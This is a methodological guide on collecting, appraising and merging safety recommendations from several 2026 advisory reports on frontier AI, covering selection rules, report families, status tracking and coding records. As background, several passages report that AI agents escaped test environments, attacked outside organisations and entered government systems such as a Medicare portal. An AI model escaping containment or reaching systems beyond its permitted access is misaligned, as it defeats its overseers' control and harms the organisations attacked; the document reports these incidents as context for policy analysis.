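# Comparing and merging safety recommendations from advisory reports on frontier AI

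## Advisory reports on frontier AI and why their recommendations overlap

An advisory report gives a government or an international body advice from a commission, committee or expert panel, but does not make law. Such reports on frontier AI have become frequent. British, Californian, Australian and European bodies published four in about three weeks in late 2026. Much of what they propose is the same, or nearly the same, in different words. Anyone who wants to use the reports together, such as a ministry drafting a bill or a researcher surveying expert opinion, has to work out which proposals match, where they conflict and what none of the reports cover.

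Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI, which can serve many purposes, from conventional tools that perform a specific task. Models at the frontier in mid-2025 had fallen well behind it by November 2026, so two reports can use the term for different systems. Legislators usually want a fixed threshold instead. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 of 2025 (SB 53), applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

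### What counts as a recommendation

A recommendation is a non-binding proposal that an actor do something. Evidence can support it but cannot make it true or false. Advisory reports mix recommendations with other kinds of statement, which makes the recommendations hard to count.

Incident reporting illustrates most of the differences. The UK committee's statement that Britain lacks mandatory reporting of AI incidents is a *finding*, because it describes the current situation and a critic could refute it by pointing to a statute. SCL, a British society for technology law, summarises the committee's recommendation that the Government introduce such reporting. In California, part of the same measure is already a *legal duty*. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that SB 53 obliges large developers to report critical safety incidents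 to the state. The California Legislature attached a civil penalty for noncompliance.

A *principle* names a value or a standard and leaves open who should do what. *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, written by advisers to the European Commission in the Ethics Advice Mechanism, treats safety and security as "absolute prerequisites" for AI development. This remains a principle until someone specifies who must act and what they must do. A *company commitment* is a promise that the company can withdraw. According to SCL, developers told British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee also heard that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its own systems meet it.

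A statement's verb is a poor guide to what kind of statement it is. An Australian parliamentary committee wrote that AI companies "must pay for that Australian content first", but this does not oblige any company to pay. As the law firm Piper Alderman points out in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's recommendations do not themselves change current law. The authority behind a statement matters more than its verb, and that authority can vary from place to place. The California Assembly describes SB 53 as requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so a promise in such a framework carries legal weight in California that it may lack elsewhere.

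Some advisory bodies separate their findings from their recommendations. The US House of Representatives task force on AI counted 66 findings and 89 recommendations, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. The UK committee combines them in an eight-page section headed "Conclusions and recommendations", so a reader has to separate the two before counting either.

### Five reports from 2026

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is a departmental select committee that the House of Commons appoints to examine the spending, administration and policy of the ministry of the same name. *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), the first report from the committee's long-term inquiry into AI, groups its safety recommendations around ten gaps in British safeguards.

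California's report began with an executive order on 18 September 2026, in which Governor Gavin Newsom directed the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes in state law by 16 November. Accounts of the report differ enough that someone compiling a database could enter it twice by mistake. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* credits a panel of four experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Turkish agency Anadolu, gives the title as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, names the Government Operations Agency as the author, and dates publication to 16 November. The governor announced the report two days later, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

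The number of recommendations also varies between summaries of the report. The governor's release, much of which Random Lengths News reprinted, condenses the report into three proposals. CalMatters describes an emergency shutdown power and independent testing, then lists nine more items. Neither count is wrong, because the two summaries divide the same text differently.

Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a cross-party committee of both houses of Parliament, produced a report family, meaning all the documents from one advisory process. It sent early recommendations to the Prime Minister in a letter of 12 October 2026, then published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, with 46 recommendations and a dissenting report by Senator Pocock. Only some of the 46 concern frontier AI, while others deal with copyright, data centres and workplace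 monitoring.

The European text is a joint statement by two advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. People may loosely call it an EGE opinion, which leaves out the second body. The EGE gives the European Commission independent ethics advice, on request or on its own initiative. The statement's abstract gives its recommendations in unnumbered prose, so any total depends on how the reader divides them.

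The fifth report, the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, may contain no recommendations. The panel presents it as a scientific assessment with findings in seven domains, and announces no recommendations in presenting it. The report's central warning, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, is itself a finding. This fits the panel's mandate, since the General Assembly, in the 2025 resolution that created the panel, asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. It is sensible to treat the report as evidence by default and give it no recommendation records, unless a passage calls on an identifiable actor to act. Such a passage is most likely to be in the domain on management, governance and reliability.

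| Body | Date | Addressee | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | 18 November 2026 | UK Government | Grouped around ten gaps |
| California agencies and expert panel | Announced 18 November 2026 | Governor; most proposals need the Legislature | Three headline proposals in the governor's release; more in press summaries |
| Australian Joint Select Committee on AI | Letter 12 October 2026; final report by 2 December | Australian Government | 46 |
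| EGE and Group of Chief Scientific Advisors | 16 November 2026 | European Commission | Unnumbered in the abstract |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 1 July 2026 | UN member states, through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance | None announced |

### Why the reports resemble each other

The same series of incidents lies behind most of these reports. During 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked outside organisations. CalMatters reported that Newsom's order responded to those attacks. The Australian committee wrote its letter after it emerged that experimental OpenAI models had entered government websites without permission, including a portal with Medicare statistics, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.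 The UK committee's summary also refers to agents that escaped test environments and accessed government systems. Committees responding to the same failures tend to recommend the same remedies, such as containment, incident reporting and a power to shut systems down.

The incidents explain the timing better than the content, though. The reports of late 2026 drew on proposals that were already in circulation. Newsom's order revived ideas from Senate Bill 1047, which he had vetoed in 2024 and which included outside safety audits and a "kill switch". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an earlier expert group, set out what Government Technology called key principles and concluded that the industry needs independent evaluation.

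Recommendations also overlap because different inquiries hear from the same witnesses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all sent executives to the UK business committee, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. Meta and Microsoft had given evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. People also move between advisory groups and AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the group behind California's 2025 report, as TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* records, and by November 2026 he was responding to the report's successor as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

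This evidence is weaker than the evidence on incidents. It shows that committees hear from the same companies, but a committee may well reject what a company tells it. The UK committee, for example, heard the developers' assurances and still asked for a statutory regulator.

Committees with different mandates also make similar recommendations, even within one parliament. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. Two months later the business committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator. The first committee started from human rights and the second from a ministry's policy, but both made similar requests to the same government. They also considered some of the same events. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* connects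 the human rights committee's concern about loss of control with the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

The UK committee notes that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. The governments of the UK, Australia and California are therefore receiving advice about many of the same developers.

### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

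The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has terms for three conditions found among programmes, and each condition has a counterpart among recommendations.

| Term | Among programmes, as GAO defines it | Among recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | More than one agency, or more than one part of an agency, works in the same broad area of national need, and there is room to improve the service | Several bodies advise on the same broad problem without a common frame |
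| Overlap | Several agencies or programmes have similar goals, use similar activities or strategies to reach them, or serve similar beneficiaries | Two recommendations share part of their content, but carrying out one does not fully carry out the other |
| Duplication | Two or more agencies or programmes engage in the same activities or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries | Two recommendations ask the same kind of actor for the same action under the same conditions |

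The two British committees are an example of fragmentation, and the regulators they propose are an example of overlap. One committee wants a single body for the entire AI supply chain. The other wants a body that is separate from the AI Security Institute (the government's model-testing centre) and has powers to pause high-risk training or prohibit deployment. Setting up either regulator might leave part of the other committee's request unmet. The best candidate for duplication is in the Australian report family, where the October letter and the final report both recommend clear deadlines by which frontier developers must report incidents. If the conditions match, one entry can stand for both.

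GAO's terms need some adjustment to apply to recommendations. A programme has beneficiaries, while a recommendation has an addressee who should act and often a second party, such as a developer, whom the action would constrain. A matching rule has to compare both. Location also matters. Two agencies that run the same programme for the same people may waste money, but Britain and Australia each need their own reporting law, so duplicate recommendations to the two governments waste only the time of someone who reads them side by side. The definition of a duplicate therefore refers to the same *kind* of actor.

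When two bodies reach the same proposal separately, the second adds support to the first, and a merge that discards the sources loses that evidence. GAO similarly accepts that the nature or size of a task may warrant some duplication or overlap among programmes.

### What unmerged recommendations cost

AI governance has no good study of how uncoordinated advice affects its recipients, but English healthcare has at least a careful description. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, published *Recommendations but no action* on behalf of a group of national health bodies. Healthcare providers told the group that they were "swamped". Some had received hundreds of recommendations from various organisations and did not know where to start. Some recommendations duplicated or contradicted others, so a hospital could not simply implement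 them one by one.

The recommendations took time to read, and most came without an estimate of what they would cost to implement. Those that fit existing funding were more likely to go ahead. Providers interpreted unclear wording in different ways. They also felt unable to reject a recommendation labelled "safety", even one that was irrelevant to their patients, because staff or the public might see the refusal as defensive. Few recommendations required a formal reply, and hardly anyone checked what happened after a reply arrived. Macrae (2025), in *Why safety recommendations don't (always) work*, calls the underlying difficulty the "Abundance Problem", in which large numbers of recommendations from many sources can overwhelm the recipient's capacity to respond.

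HSSIB's group found several attempts to fix the problem. NHS England built a searchable register of 708 recommendations on maternity and newborn care. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims, put 21 recommendations from three reviews of emergency medicine on a single screen. Staff at the ten hospital trusts that tried the tool said it saved time. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which issued hundreds of recommendations in the 1980s and 1990s, changed how it makes them. It now describes the risk and the outcome it wants without dictating the solution, and it repeats a rejected recommendation only if it has new evidence. The Department of Health and Social Care has since planned a national mechanism to track and prioritise safety recommendations, according to HSSIB's *Mental health inpatient settings*.

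HSSIB drew its account from workshops and discussions, which show that recipients experience a burden but do not measure how large it is or how much of it duplication causes. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a government weighing advice on frontier AI faces dozens of recommendations from a handful of bodies, far fewer than an English hospital, and ministers reject committee advice without much embarrassment. The difficulties most applicable to AI are those that do not depend on volume, especially contradictory advice and wording that two readers interpret differently. The group also suggested that organisations jointly support one recommendation instead of each issuing its own, and the joint European statement is already a small precedent for this.

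### The steps of a synthesis

When reports are written without coordination, someone else has to compare and merge their recommendations afterwards. This synthesist chooses the reports, records which version of each is current, and splits their text into recommendation records, each with one proposed action and its source passage. The synthesist then sorts the records into shared categories and decides which pairs are duplicates, which only overlap and which are unrelated. A second coder, human or language model, repeats a sample of these decisions to test whether the rules give stable results. Once the clusters are settled, the synthesist looks for contradictions, counts how many independent sources support each proposal, and compares the whole set with a reference list to find gaps.

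## Choosing the reports and keeping the collection current

A reviewer can skew a collection of advisory reports by choosing which documents to include, before reading any recommendations. Written eligibility rules do not remove this skew, but they let readers see it and let someone else repeat the selection.

### Eligibility rules

The selection rules need to cover the type of body that issued a report, the report's date, jurisdiction and language, and how much of it concerns frontier AI. Most documents are easy to include or exclude, so the rules matter mainly for borderline cases.

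The type of body that wrote a document matters more than the document's format. The Australian committee's letter to the Prime Minister contained over six pages of suggestions and clearly belongs in the collection. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether voluntary company commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She proposed no action, so her letter stays out. The AI Security Institute's (2026) letter of 29 November to the British Prime Minister is harder to place, because the institute is part of the government it was writing to. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes the letter as a briefing on growing risks. It is best to treat the letter as evidence, like the UN panel's report, unless a passage asks the Prime Minister to do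 something.

A rule that a report must be mostly about frontier AI would exclude the Australian final report. Piper Alderman traces its main proposals for frontier developers to recommendations 1 to 6, out of 46. Recommendation 44, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, is about helping organisations, especially small and medium-sized businesses, become more productive with AI. A better rule admits any report with at least one recommendation on frontier AI and then filters the individual records. This rule would probably still exclude the Parliament of Australia's report on public-sector AI, although its *List of recommendations* includes a statutory joint committee to oversee the technology, similar to the standing committee proposed in the 2026 report.

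Every selection rule skews the results. Including only official bodies leaves out companies and campaign groups, so the collection will probably look more moderate than the wider debate. A start date of July 2026 would select advice written after that summer's AI agent incidents and exaggerate how much advisers normally care about containment. An earlier date would bring in advice about models that are now outdated. Including only countries with active AI inquiries favours rich countries with well-staffed parliaments.

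An English-only rule would cover all five example reports but miss any parliamentary report that exists only in, say, Japanese or Portuguese. Morrison and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of English-only meta-analyses in medicine and found no systematic bias in the estimated treatment effects. That finding may not apply to policy recommendations, because a recommendation depends on the law and politics of the country it was written for, while a drug should work about equally well whatever language the trial is published in. A synthesist who cannot read a report should at least list it as found but unread, and should store the original passage beside any translation, since the difference between "should" and "must" is easily lost.

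### Searching systematically

Picking documents that everyone in the field knows is quick and may be enough for a first taxonomy, such as the one for which a team at MIT selected 13 documents. It cannot support a claim that most reports favour a measure or that none mention it, because the reasons reports become well known are related to what they recommend. Often a report is well known because it came from a large parliament, was covered by an English-speaking press or made a striking proposal.

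*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, takes a middle course. Its criteria are deliberately broad and admit even work on other technologies if it offers lessons for AI. The review estimates that it captured at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, and warns that it will soon be out of date. That estimate is a guess, but a useful one, and few people who choose documents by reputation estimate their coverage at all.

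In a systematic search, the reviewer decides in advance where to look and which terms to use. Academic databases hold few advisory reports, so the search has to cover parliamentary committee pages, government publication sites, the UN document system and the websites of standing advisory bodies. The reviewer can find more reports through notes from law firms and the references in reports already found. For each search, the reviewer logs the date, the site, the exact terms, the number of results and a reason for each exclusion. PRISMA 2020, the reporting standard for systematic reviews in health research, includes a flow diagram for the numbers of results and exclusions.

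None of the five example reports has "frontier" in its title. *Advanced AI Governance* lists a dozen names for advanced AI, including "general-purpose AI system" and "highly capable foundation models", and the synthesist should search the full text of reports for several of them. They can test the terms by checking that the search finds the reports they already know about. If it misses one, such as *Guardrails for growth*, the terms are too narrow.

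### Grouping documents into report families

A report family should contain the reports from one inquiry, not everything published by the body that runs it. *Guardrails for growth* was the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's eleventh report of the 2026–27 session, and the other ten do not belong in its family merely because the same MPs wrote them. Later reports from the committee's long-term AI inquiry belong in the family. Each document gets its own identifier and a family identifier. Counts of support use families, not documents, so a committee that makes the same recommendation in an interim letter and a final report counts once. Families can still share experts and evidence, which is a separate problem.

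Families also help match replies to reports. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence published an interim report in October 2024 and a final report in November 2024 (Australian Government, 2026). The Australian Government answered both in one document. Without the family link, someone would look for a separate reply to the interim report.

A dissenting report belongs in the same family as the main report but should be labelled as a dissent. *Dissenting report*, by McGrath and Reynolds, responds to the Senate committee's recommendations. It is on a separate page of the parliamentary website, so anyone who downloaded only the list of recommendations would miss it. Its proposals should be stored as those of the dissenting members, not the committee.

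### The Australian sequence of 2026

The Australian documents appeared within a few months of each other, and some respond to others. In July 2026, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton's *AI in Australia's interests* promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. Parliament established the joint select committee in August. In September, after OpenAI disclosed the June breach of the Medicare portal, the government commissioned a Rapid Review by officials.

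In its letter of 12 October, the committee asked the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also asked that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. On 10 November the government announced mandatory protections and a regulator to enforce them. The government also released the Rapid Review's 18 recommendations that day and accepted all of them, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported. The committee had published its final report by 24 November.

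| Document | Date in 2026 | How to enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers' release on AI standards | July | Context; neither source nor response |
| Committee's letter | 12 October | Source; first version in the committee's family |
| Rapid Review recommendations | 10 November | Source; a separate family |
| Government announcement | 10 November | Response to the letter and the Rapid Review |
| Committee's final report | By 24 November | Source; current version in the committee's family |
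| Senator Pocock's dissent | With the final report | Source; same family, labelled as dissent |

The Rapid Review counts as a source because officials, like California's agencies, published proposals that the government could have declined. The government accepted the review in full, which is unsurprising because the Prime Minister's own department led it.

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) found that each of the six obligations in the announcement reflects a recommendation in the letter. But the six omit the letter's recommendation of early access for security agencies, and ministers said nothing about the committee's request to examine copyright. The announcement also requires companies to "allow independent evaluation", which is looser than requiring them to accept resident experts. A synthesist therefore has to link the announcement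 to individual recommendations rather than mark the whole letter as accepted.

The match also does not show that the committee persuaded the government, because ministers had promised standards before the committee existed. The government may instead have influenced the committee. Senator David Pocock said that the Prime Minister's office had checked and annotated the letter before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw the annotations, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Similarly, the final report proposes an AI safety regulator, but the committee notes that the Prime Minister had announced one beforehand. The proposal still counts as a recommendation, but the announcement cannot count as a reply to it.

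### Appraising how a report was made

Two reports can make the same recommendation after very different amounts of work. Medicine has a standard tool for checking this, AGREE II, which Brouwers and colleagues published in 2010 for clinical guidelines. At least two appraisers rate 23 items from 1 to 7. The items fall into six domains: scope and purpose, stakeholder involvement, rigour of development, clarity of presentation, applicability, and editorial independence. Each domain gets a score:

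Domain score = (points given − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible) × 100%

Editorial independence has two items, one on the influence of the funding body and one on competing interests. With two appraisers, the lowest possible total is 4 and the highest is 28. If one gives 3 and 5 and the other gives 2 and 4, the total is 14 and the score is (14 − 4)/(28 − 4), or about 42%.

Several items work for advisory reports once someone rewords them.

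| AGREE II item | Version for an advisory report | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit link between recommendations and evidence | Does each recommendation cite a finding, document or witness? | Paragraph references |
| Methods for formulating recommendations | Did members vote, and did anyone dissent? | Minutes and dissenting reports |
| Influence of the funding body | Could the recipient change the text before publication? | Press reports, published correspondence |
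| Competing interests | Did members and advisers declare their interests? | Registers, later appointments |
| Resource implications | Did the body estimate what the measure would cost? | Main text and annexes |

The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made its process fairly easy to check by publishing formal minutes and lists of witnesses and written evidence with its report. Its members were seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat MPs, and the minutes should show whether its proposals had support from more than one party or were carried by a majority vote.

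An adviser can also acquire a conflict of interest after giving advice. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to keep the chair of ARIA, a public research funder. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made. An appraiser should therefore record the date of each check of interests and repeat the check when the collection is updated.

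Some AGREE II items do not transfer to advisory reports on AI. The item on the patient population has no real counterpart. The items on searching systematically for evidence and on the criteria for selecting it suit a guideline group that reviews clinical trials, but a parliamentary committee invites witnesses and publishes a call for submissions. Nearly every committee would score close to 1 on these items, so the scores would not separate careful inquiries from careless ones. It is more useful to ask whom the committee heard and whether it published their evidence.

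The item on external review can even be misleading. A guideline gains points when outside experts review it before publication, but showing a draft report to the government that will receive it may threaten the report's independence. In the Australian case, the committee's chair and co-chair insisted that it was working independently, and the chair said that members had reached consensus on the letter, but Pocock said there had been no time to consider changes. An appraiser who was not present should record the dispute and explain the rating.

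AGREE II's developers advise against adding the domain scores into one total, and they set no pass mark. A version adapted to AI advice would also need its own trials before anyone relied on its scores. AGREE-HS, a shorter 2018 instrument for health systems guidance, is closer to public policy and may be a better starting point. Ratings from either instrument describe how a body worked. A committee can follow a poor process and still give good advice, so low scores should appear beside the records and are not a reason to delete them.

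### Recording status and updating it

Each recommendation record needs a status, with a date and the passage that supports it. Five status values are enough for most purposes. The examples show statuses as of early December 2026.

| Status | Evidence required | Australian example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The recommendation is public and the addressee has taken no clear position | The letter's request to examine copyright |
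| Accepted | The addressee has publicly committed to the action as worded | The Rapid Review's 18 recommendations |
| Rejected | The addressee has publicly declined | None so far |
| Enacted | The law is in force, or the addressee has completed a non-legislative action | None so far |
| Superseded | A later document in the same family replaces the recommendation | The letter's version of limited-use protections |

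Limited-use protections restrict how regulators may use what a company tells them about an incident. The committee's letter proposed expanding these protections for information that companies disclose voluntarily. According to Piper Alderman, the committee's final report extended the idea to information that companies are required to give certain authorities. The letter's version is therefore listed as superseded and the final report's version as proposed. The government has accepted the Rapid Review's recommendation to explore similar protections, but the committee's version remains listed as proposed because agreeing to explore protections does not commit the government to adopting them.

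The same caution applies to criminal law. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reported that the review recommended a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop a model doing harm. Piper Alderman describes the recommendation as being only to consider criminal law reform, and accepting that would commit the government to very little. Both accounts are summaries, so the synthesist should code this record from the review's own text. The new regulator's status is "accepted" at most, because ministers were still writing the legislation when they announced it.

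A recommendation can be both accepted and superseded, because "superseded" describes the text while the other four values describe what the addressee has done. The simplest solution is to keep a dated log for each record and never overwrite an entry.

A workable update rule is to check every open record once a quarter, and also whenever an addressee replies, a family gains a document or a relevant law passes. The person checking records the date of the check even if nothing has changed. If a final report leaves out an interim recommendation without comment, the record stays as "proposed" with the note "not repeated", because the omission alone doesn't show that the recommendation was withdrawn. Each published analysis should use a frozen, dated copy of the collection.

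The interval between checks is a matter of judgement. Australia's committee on adopting AI issued its final report about six weeks after its letter, but the government took about sixteen months to respond, so a record can stay at "proposed" for a long time without anyone having rejected it.

### How existing systems track recommendations

European aviation has the strictest of the three systems considered here. Under Regulation (EU) No 996/2010, anyone who receives a safety recommendation from an accident investigation authority must reply within 90 days. The reply must set out the action taken or under consideration, or give reasons for taking none. The authority then has 60 days to say whether it finds the reply adequate, which makes it harder for a recipient to pass off a vague reply as agreement. A separate check is still needed to establish whether the recipient did what it promised.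 Authorities enter their recommendations and the replies in a shared European database, the Safety Recommendations Information System.

The Universal Human Rights Index, run by the UN human rights office, is stronger on classification. Staff divide UN documents into individual recommendations and tag each by country, theme and affected group. The index covers recommendations from expert committees that monitor treaties, from independent experts, and from the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine one another's records. The country under review either "supports" or "notes" each recommendation it receives. "Notes" is often a polite refusal, but it can also mean that the government agrees with part of the proposal, so recording every "noted" recommendation as "rejected" would misrepresent some governments' positions. Governments can track implementation in a separate database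 that the UN office offers them.

By convention, the British government replies to select committee reports within two months. Departments usually reproduce each recommendation and answer it underneath, which makes matching easy, but they use no standard code for acceptance, so readers have to decide whether "we agree with the aim" counts as a yes. Benton and Russell (2013) did this by hand for seven committees and found that governments accepted about 40% of their recommendations. The aviation practice of recording the reply separately from the judgement of it is the one most worth copying for AI advice, because another coder can then disagree with the judgement and still have the original reply.

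The government's reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due around 18 January 2027 under the two-month convention. Its earlier statements do not count as a reply. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the committee's chair on 23 September that the government was keeping all potential interventions under consideration, but the report came out eight weeks after that letter. The Prime Minister later called for developers to report incidents quickly, which resembles one of the committee's recommendations. However, his call was part of a proposed international agreement and does not commit the government to a British reporting law, so that recommendation remains "proposed".

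## Turning report text into separate recommendations

Committees often ask for several things in one sentence, but a status such as "accepted" fits a record only if the record holds one proposal. To turn report text into records, a coder applying the written rules finds passages that may be recommendations, decides which ones are, splits those that ask for several things, fills in the fields, and stores the exact wording with its page number.

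### Finding candidate passages

The coder starts with the list of recommendations but also has to read the summary, the chapters and any dissents. In *Guardrails for growth*, the list begins on page 28, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also says in its summary, on page 2, that the Government "should set out a clear strategy" for how existing and new laws will work together. If the list contains the same request, the coder links the two passages and keeps one record.

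Searching the text for "should" and "must" helps but misses some recommendations. For example, the first recommendation in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) on adopting AI begins "That the Australian Government introduce" and contains neither word.

Recommendation numbers can also be ambiguous. In that inquiry's reports, "Recommendation 1" could be the committee's call for dedicated legislation on high-risk AI or the interim report's call for voluntary codes on watermarking. It could also be from *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024), which asked the government to prioritise legislation for mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period. McGrath and Reynolds reprinted the committee's first recommendation in their dissent to answer it, so a search finds that text twice. A record's identifier therefore needs the document and the author as well as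 the number.

### Deciding what counts as a recommendation

A passage counts as a recommendation if the body that issued the report is itself asking an identifiable actor to do something. The actor does not have to be named if the context makes it obvious. Four passages from the UK committee's summary show how the test works.

| Passage | Recommendation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Government "should set out a clear strategy" | Yes | The committee asks a named actor for a specific document |
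| Regulation "will need to become more flexible" | No | This is a principle, with no actor and no particular action |
| Five approaches to regulation "may be necessary" | No | The committee describes options without committing to them |
| "Lack of statutory powers for model access" | No | This is a finding about current law |

A "no" means only that this passage doesn't commit the committee, which may commit itself elsewhere. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a legislative roadmap that combines most of the five approaches. The coder should look for the firmer passage where the committee says this and code it.

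The coder should not supply a remedy for a gap that a report identifies, because one gap can have several possible remedies. Parliament could close the gap in model access by giving powers to the AI Security Institute or a new regulator, or by making access a condition of selling models in Britain, and each of these would be a different record. The committee says it makes recommendations on all ten gaps, so the coder can look for the remedy in the chapter on gaps and in the final list. If a report names a gap but offers no remedy anywhere, the coder stores a finding and creates no recommendation record.

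Descriptions of gaps also change as people summarise them. The committee's summary lists the "absence of mandatory incident reporting". The Society for Computers & Law adds near misses to that item and extends the next one, on deployment, to cover unsafe development as well. Both additions may come from elsewhere in the report, but a coder working only from the society's list could not tell whether they do.

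A report can describe a measure without recommending it. The International AI Safety Report, an international review of the scientific evidence, describes many safeguards but makes no policy recommendations, so those descriptions are not recorded as recommendations. Committees also report what witnesses want. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory incident reporting, according to Xinhua. If the committee quotes him, that passage shows OpenAI's position, and the measure counts as the committee's recommendation only if the committee recommends it in another passage.

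Some requests appear in the body of a report but not in its list of recommendations. If a request adds detail to a listed recommendation, the coder adds the detail to that record and notes where it came from. If the request is for something different, the coder creates a new record marked "body only". According to Piper Alderman, the Australian committee recommends encouraging commercial licensing deals for training data. The committee also states that companies training AI in Australia should have to negotiate a deal when rights holders are easy to identify. Encouraging deals and requiring negotiation are different actions, so they need separate records even though the subject is the same.

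The "body only" mark is useful later because a government usually answers the numbered list and may never reply to a request outside it. Members may also have left the request out of the list on purpose, perhaps because they could not agree on it.

### Splitting compound recommendations

An action gets its own record if it makes sense by itself and the addressee could accept it while refusing the others. If one action applies to several items, they stay in the same record unless the source sets different conditions or deadlines for them.

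Paragraph 2.92 of the Parliament of Australia's *The Future of Work* (2025) lists three items under one opening phrase: classify AI used for employment purposes as high-risk, adopt a department's proposed guardrails, and put more industry representatives on an expert group. The government could do any one of these without the others, so each gets its own record. The first item names nine employment purposes, from recruitment to termination, but it stays as one record because the action is the same for all nine.

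Paragraph 4.34 of the earlier Parliament of Australia report on public-sector AI also includes a list. The paragraph proposes a statutory joint committee, and the list sets out what the founding Act should contain, such as automatic referral of any legislation on these technologies to the committee. Automatic referral makes no sense without the committee, so the paragraph is one record, with the provisions stored as details.

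The new British regulator falls between these two cases. The Society for Computers & Law describes a body that could order outside checks of developers' safety claims, halt risky training and tests, hold back or ban a model's deployment, and suspend services with uncontrollable risks. Parliament could create the regulator without the power to pause training, or give that power to an existing regulator, so the coder should make one record for the new body and one for each of the four powers.

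A recommendation is not compound just because it names several participants. In recommendation 44 of the Australian final report, the committee asks government to work with unions and industry on productivity, according to Dynamic Business. The government has one task and two partners, so one record is enough.

### How the size of a record changes the counts

Suppose that three invented reports make these recommendations:

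- Report A has one numbered recommendation. Laboratories should monitor risks, report cyberattacks and losses of control, allow independent evaluation, and undergo audits.
- Report B has two. Laboratories should report cyberattacks and losses of control, and they should allow independent evaluation.
- Report C has one. Laboratories should report cyberattacks and losses of control.

| | One record per numbered recommendation | One record per action | One record per action and incident type |
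|---|---|---|---|
| Records from A, B and C | 1, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 5, 3, 2 |
| Total records | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Records that mention incident reporting | 3 (75%) | 3 (43%) | 6 (60%) |
| Distinct proposals after merging duplicates | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Proposals found in all three reports | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All three reports call for incident reporting, but the coarsest count gives no shared proposals because A's long recommendation overlaps with the others without matching them. The finest count gives two, but only because the reports name two kinds of incident and each is counted separately.

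Coarse records also make a government's reply hard to classify. If ministers accept A's reporting duty but refuse its audits, neither "accepted" nor "rejected" describes a record that combines the two. The main drawback of fine records is that they take more time to compare, since seven records make 21 pairs and ten make 45.

When the rule leaves a coder unsure, it is better to split the text into separate recommendations. If each identifier includes the report's own number, anyone can regroup the pieces later without going back to the text, which they would have to do to divide a coarse record. Anyone publishing a count should state which unit it uses. Two coders applying the rule can still draw different boundaries.

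### Filling in the fields

Each record contains the source passage, its location, and nine other fields. Recommendation 3 of Australia's Rapid Review is a good first example because an online news report, Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), quotes its wording.

| Field | What it holds | Rapid Review, recommendation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Whom the body is advising | Australian Government |
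| Actor | Who would carry out the action | Not stated; presumably AI companies |
| Action | What the actor would do | Report, under a legal duty |
| Object | What the action applies to | Safety matters, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents |
| Triggering condition | What sets the action off | An incident; no minimum severity |
| Threshold or deadline | Any number, limit or date | "Time-bound", but no length of time |
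| Strength | How firmly the body advises the addressee | Consider |
| Jurisdiction | Where the measure would apply | Australia |
| Stated reason | Why the body wants it | Not published |

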